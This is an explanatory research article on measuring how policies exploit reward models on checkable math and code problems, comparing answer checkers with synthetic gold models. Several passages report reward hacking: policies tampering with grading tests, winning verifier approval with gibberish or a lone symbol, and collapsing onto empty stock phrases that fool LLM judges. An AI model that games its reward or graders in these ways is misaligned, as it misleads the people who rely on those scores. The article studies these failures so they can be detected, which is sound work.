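# Using math and code problems with checkable answers to measure how reward models are exploited

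## Reward models and why checkable answers expose their errors

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a problem and a proposed response and scores how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models because people cannot judge millions of responses by hand. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the reward model's score is called the proxy reward. Developers select or train the policy to raise the proxy reward, hoping this also raises the true reward, which is the quality they care about.

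Optimising a policy against a reward model improves its responses only up to a point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised policies to varying degrees against a reward model of human preferences between summaries, then asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavy optimisation. Overoptimization is this later stage, when further optimising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Exploitation is broader and includes any rise in the proxy reward that comes from the reward model's errors rather than from better responses, so a policy can exploit a reward model for some time before the true reward starts to fall.

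Paid labelers had to judge the summaries, but a program can judge math and code solutions by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Each wrong solution that the reward model scores highly is then an error that researchers can count and read.

Reward models are useful even for problems that a program can check, because the known answer is missing when people ask a language model new questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, add that most checkers give feedback only at the end of a solution, which is too sparse to improve the steps in between.

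### A right solution and a fluent wrong one

Take a small problem. A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells half of the rolls in the morning and 5 more in the afternoon. How many are left? The answer is 13. Suppose the policy writes two solutions, with these (illustrative) scores:

| | Solution A | PRM score | Solution B | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 rolls | 0.98 | The trays hold 3 × 12 = 36 rolls | 0.98 |
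| Step 2 | Half of 36 is 18, so 18 remain | 0.97 | Selling half of them leaves 18 | 0.97 |
| Step 3 | 18 − 5 = 13 | 0.95 | With the 5 more from the afternoon, that makes 18 + 5 = 23 | 0.40 |
| Whole solution, PRM | | 0.90 | | 0.38 |
| Whole solution, ORM | | 0.84 | | 0.88 |
| Exact reward | | 1 | | 0 |

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, usually its estimated chance of being correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early ORM for grade-school math. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained another language model to predict the label. These labels don't show where a solution went wrong, so an ORM can end up relying on surface signs of competent work. Solution B has such signs, since its arithmetic is right at every step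 and 23 is a meaningful quantity here (the number of rolls sold). Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their own verifier used fairly coarse heuristics, because a small verifier worked well on the output of a much larger generator.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a PRM on 800,000 of these labels. They defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the step scores. Solution B therefore gets 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.40, or 0.38. The PRM in the table catches the mistake, but a PRM can also miss it. If "5 more" next to a plus sign usually appeared in correct steps in the training data, the PRM might give the last step 0.96. Solution B would then score 0.91 and beat the correct solution.

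The two names describe where the labels come from more than the form of the output. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of model to make a prediction after every step. The ORM's label at each step recorded whether that sample eventually reached the right answer, while the PRM's recorded whether the steps so far were correct. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, the ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the step-correctness labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on, though they warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset. Other PRMs learn from labels that estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct.

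### Two ways of applying pressure

A reward model's mistakes do little harm until someone acts on its scores. The simplest way to do so is best-of-n selection, which draws n solutions from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its accuracy cannot exceed pass@n, the share of problems for which at least one of the n solutions is correct. Pass@n never falls as n grows, because extra samples never remove a correct solution, but best-of-n accuracy can fall. With 6-billion-parameter models, Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy improve up to about 400 samples per problem and then decline. They attributed the decline to solutions that fool the verifier scoring them, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool.

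Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, making high-scoring outputs more probable. A common method in math is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares solutions with one another. For each question the policy writes a group of solutions (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), the reward model scores them, and each solution gets an advantage

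$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its own score and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Training raises the probability of solutions with positive advantage and lowers the rest. Suppose the group consists of solutions A and B and two clumsy wrong ones, with ORM scores of 0.84, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.36. The advantages come to about 0.91, 1.08, −0.91 and −1.08, so the strongest push goes to the wrong solution B. An exact checker would have given rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and only A would have gained.

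Developers often add a brake, the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over outputs from the current policy, of the log of the ratio between the current policy's probability for that output and the starting policy's. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

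with $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, usually the starting one, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard way to limit overoptimization of the reward model, and its own runs used a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty charges for all movement, good or bad, so it also holds back real improvement; *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that a stronger one limits reward gains. Some recent recipes leave it out, among them *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), where a rule-based checker supplies the reward. Two experiments on the same reward model can therefore differ a good deal in how far they let the policy travel.

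KL divergence also puts best-of-n on the same scale, since selecting from n samples moves the output distribution by about log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, that is 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.0 for n = 400. Quadrupling the samples adds only about 1.4, whereas a training run without a penalty has no such built-in limit.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs does not settle the matter

Evaluators usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. They use a fixed set of pairs, each with a known better and worse answer, and don't optimize the answers to score well with the reward model.

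A reward model can score well on a fixed test set and still be easy to exploit. Suppose that one in every thousand solutions from a policy is wrong and yet scores higher than any right solution. A test set of 500 pairs drawn from that policy contains about one such solution. The reward model misranks that pair, and its accuracy is 99.8% if all the other rankings are right. Best-of-10 selection will encounter such a solution on about 1% of problems, and best-of-1,000 on about 63%. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each time the policy produces one of these solutions, training makes similar ones more common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where the score follows superficial correlates of quality. A fixed test set can have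 the same gap, since its compilers gathered the answers before the optimisation began.

How much does accuracy predict in practice? Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each of the ten in turn played the true reward while the other nine served as proxies, which makes 90 pairings. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and computed

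$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is a policy optimised directly against the true reward with the same settings. The ratio is the share of the available gain achieved by optimising against the proxy.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of ranked answers, correlated with this outcome at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to slightly understate a correlation of 0.75. They also found that reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. This finding is more useful, because a developer choosing between two good reward models is usually comparing models of similar accuracy. For math prompts alone, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was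 0.61 under best-of-n and only 0.15 under PPO.

One of their results complicates the explanation based on unfamiliar outputs. Drawing the test answers from the model about to be optimised did not reliably improve the prediction. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the test pairs compared high-ranking answers with middling ones, perhaps because a heavily optimised policy ends up producing answers in that range, while an unoptimised one rarely does.

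The true reward in these results was itself a learned model of the same kind as the proxies, but evidence from ordinary reward models points the same way. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), PPO produced similarly good policies with every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Theory also suggests that accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well a policy will train, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that barely separates the policy's likely outputs makes learning slow even if it ranks every pair correctly, so a less accurate model with more widely spread scores can lead to faster learning. Slow learning is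 a different problem from exploitation, but an accuracy figure doesn't reveal either.

### The basic measurement

Researchers optimise the policy against the proxy reward alone. At each value of n or training checkpoint, they also compute the exact reward on the same outputs, but keep it out of the optimisation. They then look for the point where the two rewards diverge. If the proxy rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while accuracy rises only from 50% to 55%, much of the proxy's rise is probably exploitation, though the size of the gap depends on how well the scores matched real probabilities at the start. Once accuracy starts to fall, overoptimization has begun. Gao, Schulman and Hilton drew the best-known curves of this kind with a large reward model in place of the true reward, a set-up that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. With checkable answers, researchers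 can measure actual correctness instead.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy rose and then levelled off. When training continued far past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, so the reward alone would not have revealed the failure. The policy had learned to get a "Yes" for incorrect solutions, and its reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the task. Giving the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

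The same method works when the proxy is a program. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) describes a math environment in which the policy can either solve the problem or tamper with the tests that grade it. The proxy reward is passing those tests and the true reward is mathematical correctness, so the rate of cheating is the share of responses that pass the tests but are mathematically incorrect.

With best-of-n, the exact reward also separates the policy's failures from the reward model's. The policy fails when none of the n solutions is correct, and no reward model could have helped. The reward model fails when it gives its highest score to an incorrect solution even though a correct one was available. The share of problems where the reward model fails is pass@n minus best-of-n accuracy.

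An answer check tests only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. Someone could solve the baker's problem by adding 3 and 12 to get 15, then subtracting 2 because there were two sales. The result is 13, so the exact reward is 1, and a PRM that rightly gave those steps a low score would be counted as wrong.

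## Choosing the true reward: answer checkers or synthetic gold models

In math and code, the true reward can be an exact gold, a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. Where no such program exists, researchers use a synthetic gold, a large reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. The best-known overoptimization curves come from a synthetic gold, so they apply to math only if the two kinds of gold give similar results.

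### The synthetic set-up

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model because fitting curves takes a great many measurements and human labels are expensive. Their experiment has four steps:

1. The policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that already follows instructions, writes two responses to the same prompt. The gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, scores both, and the researchers label the higher-scoring response as preferred. They make 100,000 such comparisons.
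2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn to predict these labels. They are the proxies.
3. The researchers optimise the policy against one proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty.
4. The gold model scores the optimised outputs.

Because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, the researchers shift all scores so that the starting policy averages 0. They also rescale the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average.

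They measure optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The gold reward $R$ then follows one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

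In each formula, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation reduces it. Both are fitted and depend on the proxy. The second formula fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-1,000 sampling, the KL divergence is log 1,000 − 999/1,000, or 5.91, and its square root $d$ is 2.43. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or 0.95. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, where the gold reward is 1. This takes about 147 samples, so 1,000 samples is slightly past the peak. At 60,000 samples, $d$ rises to only 3.16, but the gold reward drops to 0.66. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and bends down more gently, because log $d$ grows more slowly than $d$.

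Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the results well. They found no simple formula that fitted the proxy's own scores satisfactorily.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and the trend was smooth enough to predict peak gold reward from proxy size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, presumably because it started out better, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

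The value of $d$ does not allow a fair comparison between best-of-n and PPO, because PPO needed far more KL divergence for the same change in gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked like stopping early, since the policy followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence but stopped sooner. The researchers warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

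*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reuses the set-up with open models to test whether combining several proxies helps. Its gold model has 7 billion parameters, and its proxies have between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The researchers trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds and combined their scores in several ways, including taking the lowest score and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. They also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human labelers. Under best-of-n, with up to 12,500 samples, both rules avoided overoptimization, but a plain average did not when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the two rules also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single proxy needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

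### What changes with an exact gold

The main weakness of a synthetic gold model is that it may share errors with the proxy. Suppose the gold model scores the baker's problem as the ORM did, giving 0.88 to the wrong solution B and 0.84 to the right solution A. The pair then enters the proxy's training data with B preferred. A proxy that fits this data well learns to prefer B, and a policy optimised against it writes more solutions like B. The gold reward rises, which looks like an improvement, but an answer checker would show that accuracy fell.

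Gao and colleagues call this kind of gap between the gold labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their work. They add that the synthetic results might also not transfer because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Their gold model and proxies all started from GPT-3 models, so some shared biases would be unsurprising. The ensemble results need the same caution. Taking the lowest of five scores helps when at least one proxy doesn't overrate the response, but a bias in the gold labels affects all five proxies. The synthetic gold model has the same bias, so the experiment can't be used to detect it.

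An exact gold reward avoids this problem because the answer key doesn't depend on any model's preferences. Checkers also make mistakes, and a proxy trained on a checker's labels can learn some of them, but a fluent explanation doesn't make a wrong number match the reference answer.

An answer checker is a coarser measure than a gold model, which can score a near miss above nonsense where the checker gives both 0. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a decline of two points after the peak could easily be chance (comparing the same problems at both values of n reduces the noise somewhat). A graded score picks up smaller changes, but some of them may be unrelated to correctness.

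A checker uses almost no compute, unlike a gold model, which has to process every response it scores. But a checker only works on problems with known answers, whereas a gold model can label responses to any prompt. MATH, a standard collection of high-school problems, has 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Sampling responses takes a lot of compute with either method. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with a proxy and a gold model took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A checker would have saved only the time the gold model spent scoring.

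The labels also teach the proxy different things. In the synthetic set-up the proxy learns preferences. If $r_c$ is its score for the preferred response and $r_r$ its score for the other, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With an exact gold, the proxy can learn to predict whether a single solution is correct. Researchers can also build preference pairs from a checker's verdicts, but two right solutions or two wrong ones give no preference. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, only 18% of random pairs contain one of each.

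Many experiments that use an answer checker as the gold don't train proxy reward models on its labels. They use existing reward models, most of which were trained on human preferences about chat. When such a model prefers a wrong math solution, it may have learned its training labels badly, or the labels may have rewarded something other than correctness. With a synthetic gold model, only the first explanation is possible, because the same model provides both the training labels and the final scores. Separating the two explanations in math requires training the proxies on the checker's labels.

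### RewardMATH and the two golds side by side

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) scored the same math outputs with both an answer checker and a synthetic gold model. They first criticized RewardBench, whose math subset pairs one right solution with one wrong solution for each problem. People wrote the right solutions, and a version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback wrote the wrong ones. People often skip steps, so the right solutions are consistently shorter, and a reward model can do well by preferring short solutions. One comparison per problem is also little evidence of how the reward model would treat other mistakes. Kim and colleagues also cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in the dataset behind the subset are wrong.

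Their replacement, RewardMATH, covers 483 problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. Each problem has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from the human one, and nine wrong solutions from a pool of models (14, according to *Confidence as a Reward*, 2025). The reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. A second, more lenient measure averages the reciprocal of the correct solution's rank, so a third-place ranking scores 1/3.

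*AceMath* (2024), which used both benchmarks, describes accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's math problems and around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Part of the gap comes from RewardMATH's stricter rule, which requires the correct solution to beat all nine wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50% with two solutions but 10% with ten, and a reward model that won each comparison 87.5% of the time would win all nine only 30% of the time if the comparisons were independent. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids the stricter rule by drawing one of the nine wrong solutions at random, which brings guessing back to 50%.

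The change in the reward models' ranking is harder to explain by the stricter rule. The small model Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was near the top of RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which ranked lowest of the tested models on RewardBench. Apart from the GPT-4 family, general language models asked to grade the solutions mostly scored close to zero on RewardMATH because they gave right and wrong solutions the same grade.

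*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports two sets of optimisation runs. The first follows the synthetic set-up, with proxies trained on different amounts of data and a policy optimised by best-of-n and by PPO. The researchers plotted the gold model's score and the share of right answers against KL divergence. Proxies trained on less data peaked at a lower KL divergence, and overoptimization was visible in both measures. The second set used existing reward models as proxies, with best-of-n samples from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy specialised in math. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b overoptimized quickly despite its high RewardBench rank, while models with higher RewardMATH scores tended to lose less of their gains.

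RewardMATH changed the right solutions, the wrong solutions and the number of comparisons all at once, so these results don't show which change made the benchmark more informative. The same team separated them a year later. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, took 14 existing reward models and compared 16 ways of building a math benchmark. For each reward model they drew up to 1,024 solutions per problem, selected by its scores, and computed a single number for overoptimization:

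$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\, dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\, dx}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of optimisation, $k$ is its largest value, $f$ is the fitted curve of the true reward and $g$ is the fitted curve of the proxy reward. $\gamma$ is 0 if the two curves coincide and 1 if the area between them equals the area under $f$.

They computed $\gamma$ once with accuracy as the true reward and once with a gold model, a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the developer Skywork. For each benchmark design they then calculated r², the share of the variation in $\gamma$ between reward models that the benchmark scores account for. Some of the designs came out as follows:

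| Right solution | Wrong solutions | r², gold model (MetaMATH) | r², accuracy (MetaMATH) | r², gold model (Llama 3) | r², accuracy (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1 from GPT-4 without human-feedback training | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without human-feedback training | 0.145 | 0.179 | 0.113 | 0.117 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | 0.720 | 0.820 | 0.597 | 0.601 |
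| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.838 | 0.915 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from randomly chosen models | 0.870 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.804 |

The first row is RewardBench's design, and its scores are almost no help in predicting overoptimization. Rewriting the right solution helps a little. The biggest improvement comes from taking the wrong solution from a variety of models, even with only one per problem. Going from one wrong solution per problem to nine adds less, and three restyled versions of the same solution do worse than a single random one. The complaint about length also holds up. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), compared with 407 for machine-written ones, and Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b lost much of its score once GPT-4o had rewritten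 the right solutions.

The two gold rewards agree closely on which benchmark to trust. With the MetaMATH policy, they rank the 16 designs in the same order, except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. With Llama 3, a general-purpose policy, the two r² values never differ by more than 0.006.

For MetaMATH, r² is higher with accuracy than with the gold model in every design, by between 0.01 and 0.11. This is probably because the gold model's own mistakes add noise to $\gamma$, but that doesn't explain why the same gold model made no difference with Llama 3. Each r² comes from 14 reward models, and every design uses the same 14, so a difference of 0.1 is weak evidence for any explanation.

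The agreement is also partly due to how Kim and colleagues picked the gold model in this later work. They chose the reward model that had done best at selecting right answers from 64 samples, so they already knew it tracked accuracy well. Nobody can choose a gold model for chat this way, because chat has no answer key. Their gold model also never produced training labels for the proxies, so the experiment leaves out the most direct way for a proxy to pick up the gold model's mistakes. Agreement between a good math PRM and an answer key is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a gold model in the original set-up.

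### Do the curves keep their form when the true reward is accuracy?

The best-of-n formula describes a score that starts at 0 and has no limits, whereas accuracy starts at the share of problems the policy already solves and stays between 0 and 1. The formula can therefore describe only the change from the starting accuracy, and only over a limited range.

The limits matter less in practice than the fact that accuracy has to level off. Suppose the starting accuracy is 50%, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The curve peaks at 70% when $d = 2$ and returns to 50% at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million samples per problem. It falls below 0% only at $d = 5.7$, far beyond any feasible n. Accuracy levels off because, as n grows, the solution with the highest proxy score on a given problem eventually stops changing, and it is either right or wrong. More samples then make no difference, whereas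 the accuracy given by the formula keeps falling.

The usual explanation for the shape of the curve also changes. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, choosing outputs with a higher proxy score raises the expected gold score by the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of the rise in the proxy score, where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ the noise. With equal variances, half of the proxy's rise is real. The gold score never falls in this model, so they attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy trained on.

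A reward of 0 or 1 is not normally distributed, so the fixed fraction no longer applies. If the noise in every solution's score follows the same normal distribution, the chance that a solution is right approaches 1 as its score rises. More samples would then keep improving accuracy on any problem the policy can solve at all. So a decline in accuracy, like a decline in a gold score, shows that the proxy's errors are worse than this noise.

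The direct evidence on the curve is encouraging but limited. Kim and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to their 2025 results and report a good match. But their data stop at n = 1,024, and a formula with two free parameters can fit almost any gentle rise and fall over that range, so this is a weaker test than predicting results at n = 60,000 in advance. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula on accuracy.

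### Which question calls for which gold

An exact answer checker is the better choice for testing whether a particular reward model can be trusted with math or code, because a gold model that makes the same mistakes would hide cases where the reward model rewards wrong solutions. A checker is also better for testing a remedy such as an ensemble, because the remaining errors are likely to be those that all its members share, and a gold model may also make them.

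A synthetic gold model is useful when the experimenter needs to control the true reward. Wen and colleagues used each of ten reward models in turn as the true reward, which they couldn't have done with an answer key because it defines only one true reward per problem. A synthetic gold model is also the practical choice for prompts without known answers, and for qualities such as tone or clarity that comparing final answers doesn't measure.

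Researchers don't need a synthetic gold model to study the effects of proxy size, the amount of training data or label noise, although the best-known results on these questions come from one. In math, they can train proxies of different sizes on a checker's labels, flip some of those labels, and measure accuracy directly. This keeps the experimental control of the original set-up and removes errors caused by a gold model's biases.

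Researchers who are mainly interested in chat can learn the most by scoring the same math outputs with both an answer checker and a gold model. This takes little more work than using a gold model alone, and every output that the gold model scores highly but the checker rejects is a mistake that would have gone unnoticed without an answer key. The researchers should choose the gold model without looking at its math accuracy, since that is how they will have to choose one for chat.

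## Checking the answer checker and the test suite

Answer checkers and test suites make two kinds of mistake, false accepts and false rejects. The false-accept rate $a$ is the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts, and the false-reject rate $b$ is the share of right solutions that it rejects. Researchers who use a checker as the true reward need to know both rates and whether either changes as optimisation changes the solutions.

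### Answer checkers mostly reject right answers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a solution, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. In the baker's problem, where the reference answer is 13, a checker that looks for a boxed number finds nothing if the solution ends with "so 13 rolls are left", and a checker that compares characters may reject "13.0". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports that extraction alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

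The comparison step varies just as much. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that rewrote reference answers in forms certified to be mathematically identical, then gave them to four configurations of widely used checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which is what a relative tolerance of 0.01% would produce.

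Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured three common rule-based checkers on ordinary model output. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, had language models solve them, and asked GPT-4o whether each final answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed with two human annotators with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. More than 99% of the answers a checker accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and as few as 78% on the harder Skywork-OR1 set. Rule-based checkers have trouble matching equal quantities in different units, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes.

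The checkers also rejected more correct answers when a stronger model wrote them, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. A policy in an overoptimization study could therefore seem to level off while it is still improving.

A checker with a precision above 99% can still have a false-accept rate $a$ well above 1%. Suppose its precision is 99% and its false-reject rate is 14%. If the policy gets 650 of 1,000 problems right, the checker accepts 559 right solutions and about 6 of the 350 wrong ones, so $a$ is under 2%. If the policy gets 950 right and the precision stays the same, the checker accepts about 8 of the 50 wrong ones, so $a$ is 16%. Precision measured on one policy is therefore a poor guide to how often the checker accepts a better policy's wrong solutions.

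False rejects also weaken training. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of solutions that all get the same reward, so a problem drops out of training when the checker rejects every correct solution to it. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model to a rule-based checker to recover such solutions. To measure how many problems are lost, it compares the share with mixed rewards under the rule-based verdicts to the share under a language model's labels. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and that repairing the false rejects raised the trained policy's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

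### Learned verifiers turn the gold back into a proxy

A learned verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer matches the reference and can recognise equivalent forms that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues used one to check only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed set of answers, this raised recall (the share of right answers accepted) by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the combined checker. Its average accuracy on six math benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with the rules alone.

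Fine-tuning a learned verifier for the task made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but it failed when used in training. After about 450 steps the training reward surged, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers on 471 problems with 13 types of false answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and text asserting that the answer is correct. They counted how often each verifier accepted one. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before deciding were vulnerable to many of the types. Larger models were usually harder to fool. Verifiers that output only a verdict resisted almost all the attacks, and one of them also stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout a training run. Another verifier failed many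 of the attacks, but no policy exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find its flaws, so a training run without exploitation doesn't show that a verifier is safe for a stronger policy.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found similar flaws in much larger judges. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When a policy was trained against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs became the same empty phrase. Huang and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of only 1.2% against Qwen2.5-72B. The attack patterns and the judge's instructions probably matter as much as the model, so a low rate in one attack test is weak evidence that a judge is robust.

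A learned verifier is therefore another proxy reward, even though it has access to the reference answer. Using it only for measurement helps, because the policy then gets no reward for exploiting the verifier's errors. But the verifier may still make the same errors as the reward model under test, as a synthetic gold reward model can. The GPT-4o verdicts above could have this problem too, since GPT-4o was compared with human annotators on ordinary answers rather than gibberish.

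Rule-based checkers aren't always available, but they can accept far fewer wrong answers than a language model used as the verifier. In one MATH500 study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

### Right answers can come from unsound reasoning

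Even a perfect answer checker can be the wrong true reward if researchers care about the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They collected 204 competition problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the preliminary contest of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning dataset. Of these, 146 require an answer and the rest require a proof. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with long experience of competitions then judged the reasoning, using the official solutions as a reference, and each annotation went through three rounds of review by different annotators.

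On the 146 answer-finding problems, 80.1% of the final answers were right but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. One common fault was guessing a pattern from a few examples without proving it. On the IMO problems, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, but none of those 13 solutions was sound.

These counts give a false-accept rate for the answer check when it is used to test whether reasoning is sound. The models produced 117 right answers, 58 of them with sound reasoning, so the check accepts 59 of the 88 unsound solutions, or 67%. The rate is probably much lower on routine problems, where guessing is less likely to give the right answer. The annotators' standard was also strict, since a single unjustified step makes a solution unsound. *ContextRL* (2026) reports that 8.9% of about 230,000 responses combined a right answer with mistaken reasoning during reinforcement learning of a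 model that handles images and text, though a reward model rather than people judged the reasoning.

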